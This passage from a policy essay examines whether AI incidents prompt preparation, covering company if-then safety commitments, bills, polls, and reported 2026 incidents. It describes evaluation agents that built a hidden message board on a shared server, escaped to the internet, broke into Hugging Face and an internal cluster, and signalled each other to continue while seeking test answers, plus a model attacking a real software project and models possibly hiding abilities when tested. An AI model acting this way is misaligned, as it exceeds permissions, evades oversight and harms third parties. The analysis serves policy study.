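If the shorter forecasts are right, a response as slow as those in four of the seven precedents would already come too late. For a response as fast as the one to the *Exxon Valdez*, the incident would have had to happen by August 2026. If 2040 is the right date, even a response as slow as the slowest precedent would come several years before it.

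The comparison makes governments look more responsive than they were. Apart from the unfinished Pandemic Agreement, it includes only events that led to a measure. It also counts only the time until governments adopted the measure, although states still had to ratify the treaties and officials had to enforce the laws. But the comparison may understate how much time governments have, because the forecast dates are for AI capabilities, and the danger might become irreversible later or not at all.

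Chance matters too, because nobody can schedule an incident. Suppose that incidents serious enough to produce a law occur at random, once every *T* years on average. If the law takes *L* years and governments need it within *D* years, the probability that it arrives in time is

1 − exp(−(*D* − *L*)/*T*)

If such an incident happens every three years on average and the law follows 17 months later, the probability that the law passes in time is 18% if governments need it within two years and 98% if they need it within 13 years. Cutting the delay to five months raises the first figure to 41% and hardly changes the second. Drafting a law in advance is therefore most valuable if AI advances quickly.

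A regulator that already has the necessary powers can act much faster than a legislature. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the American aviation regulator grounded the model within three days. It had let the planes keep flying after a similar crash in Indonesia five months earlier, so legal powers do not guarantee that a regulator will act on the first warning.

Forecasts of AI progress can also change faster than most legislatures act. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. If Erdil is right instead, legislatures have more time to pass a law, but the law could be weakened as attention fades. A law that followed an incident in 2027 would have to last 13 years.

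### Promises that take effect without a disaster

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if a model shows a specific ability. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation. A company first names a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. It then decides which test results would suggest that a model has this ability, and which safeguards such a model would need. If a model produces those results before the safeguards are ready, the company delays the model.

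The test result prompts the preparation that people usually expect an incident to prompt, and nobody has to be hurt. The company also decides what would count as evidence before it has a valuable product to defend. This partly answers the objection that people promise to act on a warning but then decide that no event qualifies as one.

Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind in September 2023. In May 2025, after about 20 months of preparation, it applied stricter security and stronger filters to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making a biological or similar weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies had the safeguards in place when they released the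 models, and neither was responding to an attack, so these are small examples of preparation without a disaster.

By December 2025 the testing organisation METR had counted 12 companies with published policies on catastrophic risk from their most advanced models. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. No Chinese developer was on the list, though several release powerful models that anyone can download. The policies vary in how firmly they tie test results to safeguards.

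The companies have also revised their promises, sometimes weakening them. In 2025, days before Anthropic applied its stricter security measures, it narrowed the range of insiders those measures had to stop. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To use the clause, OpenAI must meet several conditions, including announcing the change publicly.

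Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the world could become less safe. This argument has some merit, but it applies to almost any promise that requires one competitor to make a sacrifice the others don't. Such promises seem to hold best when the sacrifice is small, as with the early measures on ozone.

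The tests are another weak point. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability, and a company under pressure might interpret an unclear result in its own favour. Outside testers would reduce the second problem if companies gave them enough time and access.

Legislators can make these promises harder to ignore. California's AI law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that does not follow its own framework. But the company sets the thresholds itself, and it may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

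## What AI incidents and warnings have led to so far

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The intrusion hurt nobody, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", so it is an early test of whether a harmless incident can make companies and governments prepare.

The table lists the main events and measures up to the end of November 2026. A measure "names" an incident if its sponsors cited the incident as a reason, and "follows" one if it came later but its sponsors did not cite the incident as a reason. A measure "came first" if it predates the incidents of July 2026.

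| Date | Event or measure | Link to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Came first |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Came first |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports an AI-run spying campaign | Incident |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Follows the campaign, but aims at competitiveness |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Follows the campaign, but the legislature had passed the bill in June |
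| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on voluntary testing of new models | Came first |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models, until 1 July | Came first |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
| July 2026 | An Anthropic model attacks a real software project during a British government test | Incident |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI tightens its security and pauses some training | Names the Hugging Face intrusion |
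| 23 July 2026 | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which has not passed | Names the intrusion, but the draft came first |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and its chief executive calls for a slower pace | Warnings |
| 16 September 2026 | A senator's objection stops the AI Emergency Button Act | Follows |
| Late September 2026 | Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord | Follows |
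| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Names loss-of-control incidents |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | Follows, but the company says no incident prompted it |

Every binding rule in the table predates the July incidents. Two bills that have not passed, a voluntary accord, a lawsuit and some decisions by the companies came later, though not always because of the incidents. But only four and a half months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and early December. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and at that pace a law prompted by the intrusion would pass in December 2027.

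### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. To find the limits of what they could do, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI meant most agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) to work separately, on virtual computers without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

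The agents could still reach a shared server that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent in an earlier training run left a note on this server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and left their own, so the server became a message board. Two weeks later an agent used the server to reach the internet, and agents shared the method.

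Staff saw several signs of this. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. The security team rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and they treated a containment failure largely as a server fault, much as NASA had treated foam strikes as a maintenance issue.

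The agents had a new message board by 8 July. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. First they got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Next they found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. They used these and some previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copy a limited amount of private data.

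Some agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their permissions. One paused because of this, then carried on when another agent posted a signal to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks but kept going because they expected the test to check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

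Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The staff found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

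OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to the company's internal network and gained control of a research cluster. Investigators connected this to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

It is reassuring that known safeguards would probably have prevented the intrusion, although OpenAI had not applied them. The company later found that its models became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when it added the instructions and software it uses for customers. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. More alarmingly, the agents did limited harm partly because they were only seeking test answers. Agents with the same skills and a more dangerous goal could have done far more harm with the same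 access, and nobody had chosen the harmless goal as a precaution.

### What the two companies changed

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in tests. If there is a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

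These measures fix faults that the intrusion exposed, and OpenAI says they delayed its research at significant cost. They are the clearest case so far of an AI near miss leading to preparation. But OpenAI says it also added the safeguards because of the abilities of its Astra model, which was then unreleased, so it would probably have added some of them anyway. The pause did not hold the company back for long. By mid-November, an updated Astra was available to the public and roughly level with Anthropic's best model.

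The two companies drew partly different lessons. OpenAI concluded that developers need to keep tighter control over their agents. Hugging Face improved its alarms so that someone responds within minutes, even at weekends, and advised other defenders to have their own capable model ready before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the incident showed the need for "broad access to AI for every defender". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it did have trouble with the commercial ones. A law restricting downloadable models to stop attackers could also have left its staff without the tool they used.

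### A bill written before its reason

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after incidents such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

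Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to two recent incidents, the Hugging Face intrusion and the government's use of an export law against Anthropic's models in June. But Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone outside the company about the intrusion. The intrusion therefore cannot have caused Lieu and Moran to write the bill, though it gave them a much better occasion to announce it. This is how Kingdon expected policy windows to work, with a finished proposal waiting for a problem. It also shows why a sponsor's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused a measure.

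By 6 August Lieu was arguing that further unauthorised hacks by AI models made it urgent to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But in mid-September members of both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no AI legislation to move. Senator Mark Warner explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026), so he evidently did not think the intrusion had been one.

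On 16 September Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent. Rand Paul objected, and under that procedure a single objection blocks a bill. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Paul feared a broad rule would reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the dangers instead. Kennedy rejected that proposal because another study could cause more delay. Both senators were Republicans, and *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) likewise found that lawmakers disagreed about AI within their parties as well as between them.

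The critics also disagreed with the bills' supporters about what the intrusion had revealed. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said AI systems could not yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and he preferred compulsory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). OpenAI's account gives this view some support. The company could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, but that took weeks. A kill switch would have helped only after better monitoring had alerted someone to the problem.

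The White House preferred agreements to laws. Trump's technology adviser was briefed on the intrusion, and in early August officials reviewed a voluntary testing framework with four AI companies. The June executive order had already set that work in motion. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes this accord as voluntary too. It may lead to useful work, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

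California had sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents by mid-November, according to *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026). A state can sue without waiting for a policy window. The nuclear regulator had the same advantage after Three Mile Island. There was no judgment in the California case by early December, so it is too early to say whether it will change how AI companies behave.

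### Incidents that led to less

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It believed the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. Anthropic closed the accounts and improved its detection, and a House committee asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.

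Congress passed no law in response to the attack. The main federal action on AI over the next month was Trump's December order, which sought to stop states from regulating AI on the grounds that American companies needed freedom from burdensome rules to win a global race. An attack by a foreign government could have strengthened the case for restricting AI, but it can just as easily be used to argue for staying ahead of that government.

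The British incident had even smaller consequences. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

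When investigators at the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may reflect better detection of tests. The institute and Anthropic both published their findings in October, and Anthropic called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty. The episode added to what researchers know, but no known law or government order cites it.

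A series of computer outages that affected air travel, banking and email in November 2026 is harder to classify. The director of national intelligence said an investigation had found no cyberattack, and Vice President Vance said he did not see a crisis coming. But Linford reports that bank executives and the NSA had privately told Congress that companies caused some of the outages by rushing to fix software flaws that AI had found. If so, AI contributed to the disruption even though there was no cyberattack. People whose flights were cancelled had little reason to see this as a warning about AI, and Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, had to explain in a newspaper why such mostly harmless failures could one day become a disaster.

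### Rules that came before the incidents

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. The Act's stated aims were to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to give companies one set of rules across the EU. Smaller harms had already influenced the debate. In the Netherlands, for example, tax officials using a risk-scoring algorithm had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Legislators strengthened the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT showed what AI could do in November 2022, although ChatGPT had caused no large-scale harm.

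In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report argued that governments can act on good evidence about a danger before it does harm, just as people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which was less strict than the bill he had vetoed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said the RAISE Act built on California's law and was needed because the federal government had not acted. Neither governor was responding to an AI catastrophe or a near miss.

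These laws are fairly weak evidence against the claim that societies prepare only after an event. The American laws mostly concern disclosure, while the European one also makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce severe risks. None of them stops a company from building a more powerful model, so they resemble the cheap early measures on ozone more than the later ban on CFCs.

The federal actions of June 2026 responded to what new models could do. The executive order of 2 June invited companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The consulting firm EY notes that the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation. EY also notes that several developers had already agreed in May to share models.

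Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lieu's office attributed this to the models' hacking abilities, but in late June the government had still not explained why it was blocking Fable 5, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 1 July. At its request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6.

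In this episode, a government took a powerful model off the market before anyone had reported a disaster, contrary to the usual expectation. But it is a poor example of preparation, because other companies can't learn from a secret standard which safeguards they need, and the restriction lasted less than three weeks. Some companies did conclude from the unpredictable treatment that clear federal rules would serve them better, so a sudden government decision may have had some of the effect that people expect an incident to have.

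### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September, warning that powerful AI could kill everyone within the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, put the risk of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI was advancing faster than the measures meant to keep it safe and that the industry had to slow down.

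Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, added his support. Altman also promised to match one of Amodei's commitments by giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Evaluators with that access could catch problems like those OpenAI's staff missed in May and June. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never before known an industry to ask for regulation. But companies sometimes want rules that bind their competitors, and each of these executives had reason to fear slowing down alone.

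Amodei went further in a sequel on 30 November. He said Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay.

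Taken at face value, this is preparation without an event, at some cost to the company. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Six weeks is 42 days, so about

2.5 / 42 ≈ 6%

of the delay would turn into extra time for the world. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that nobody can check yet. It is plausible that the figure is small, because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and its rivals have not stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses the six weeks to fix its security, which would reduce the danger without postponing it.

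*AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people about unease at the leading AI laboratories. It reports that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. Readers cannot check anonymous interviews, but the reports are easier to believe because OpenAI had by then publicly delayed some training and Anthropic announced its own delay less than a week later.

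### What the polls show

Polls taken after the intrusion found that most Americans were worried about AI and favoured rules. In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

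It is much less clear that recent events caused this worry. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

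so the rise could easily be chance. The August poll also took place after the intrusion became public. Even if the rise was real, it is better evidence about the September warnings than about the incident.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a question from March, before any of these events. In September, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from six months earlier. This does not suggest that July's news suddenly alarmed the public, though people could have become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their answer about daily life. Asked which danger worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, although an agent acting on its own had just made headlines.

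The Pew Research Center recorded a larger shift in public opinion several years earlier. In December 2022, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, and it was still 50% in 2025. No AI disaster happened between December 2022 and August 2023, but ChatGPT spread around the world and made the technology familiar. The public may have become worried by using AI and reading about it, well before the incidents campaigners were waiting for.

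The high levels of support also suggest that public opinion is not holding Congress back. Lieu's announcement cited a survey in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The survey was by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, but even allowing for favourable wording, the result is similar to the support for background checks on gun sales after Sandy Hook, and the background-checks bill failed. People who tell a pollster they support a measure may not care enough to base their vote on it.

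### Three readings of the record

The AI companies' responses offer some support for the view that near misses lead to preparation. Within weeks of the intrusion, OpenAI had changed how it trains and monitors its models, and by the end of September the heads of the largest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. A year earlier, few people in the industry would have predicted either change. As with aviation, the organisations closest to the danger learned first. However, OpenAI had warning signs from May onwards and acted decisively only after its agents had broken into another company. Anthropic denies that its delay had anything to do with an incident.

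AI capabilities and competition explain more of what the US government did than incidents do. Its most forceful action, against Anthropic's models, came before the July incidents. Competition with China shaped the order against state laws, and worries about innovation delayed the first draft of the June order. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards partly because of what its next model could do. This reading implies that governments can respond to a test result or a demonstration without waiting for harm, but also that they may loosen the rules as soon as they fear falling behind.

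VandeHei and Allen (2026) offer a third explanation in *Behind the Curtain: When reality shouts*, an Axios column of 24 November. They had spoken to hundreds of people who build or regulate AI, and found wide agreement about the dangers and how to prevent the worst outcomes, but "no mechanism or urgency" to bring the right people together. They write that most leading companies would accept slower development and strict government oversight if their rivals did too, so somebody in government has to force them all at once. The column argues for action and does not identify most of its sources. Still, its description fits the polls and Congress, where attention has produced several bills but no law.

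The three readings largely concern different actors, so they can all be partly right. OpenAI reacted to an incident in its own systems, the administration reacted to new capabilities and to rivals, and Congress has mostly talked. But the readings imply different outcomes in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new members take office in January. If a near miss can lead to a law about as quickly as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did, the intrusion should help a bill such as the Kill Switch Act pass within about a year. If Warner is right about how Congress behaves, nothing will pass until something much worse happens.

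It may be difficult to tell which prediction was correct. Allen (2026), in *AI's 2027 reckoning*, reports that more than 50 leaders in government, business and technology unanimously expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the following 18 months. If Congress passes a law amid such attacks, its supporters will be able to cite a recent one, and nobody will know whether July's near miss would have been enough to get the law passed.
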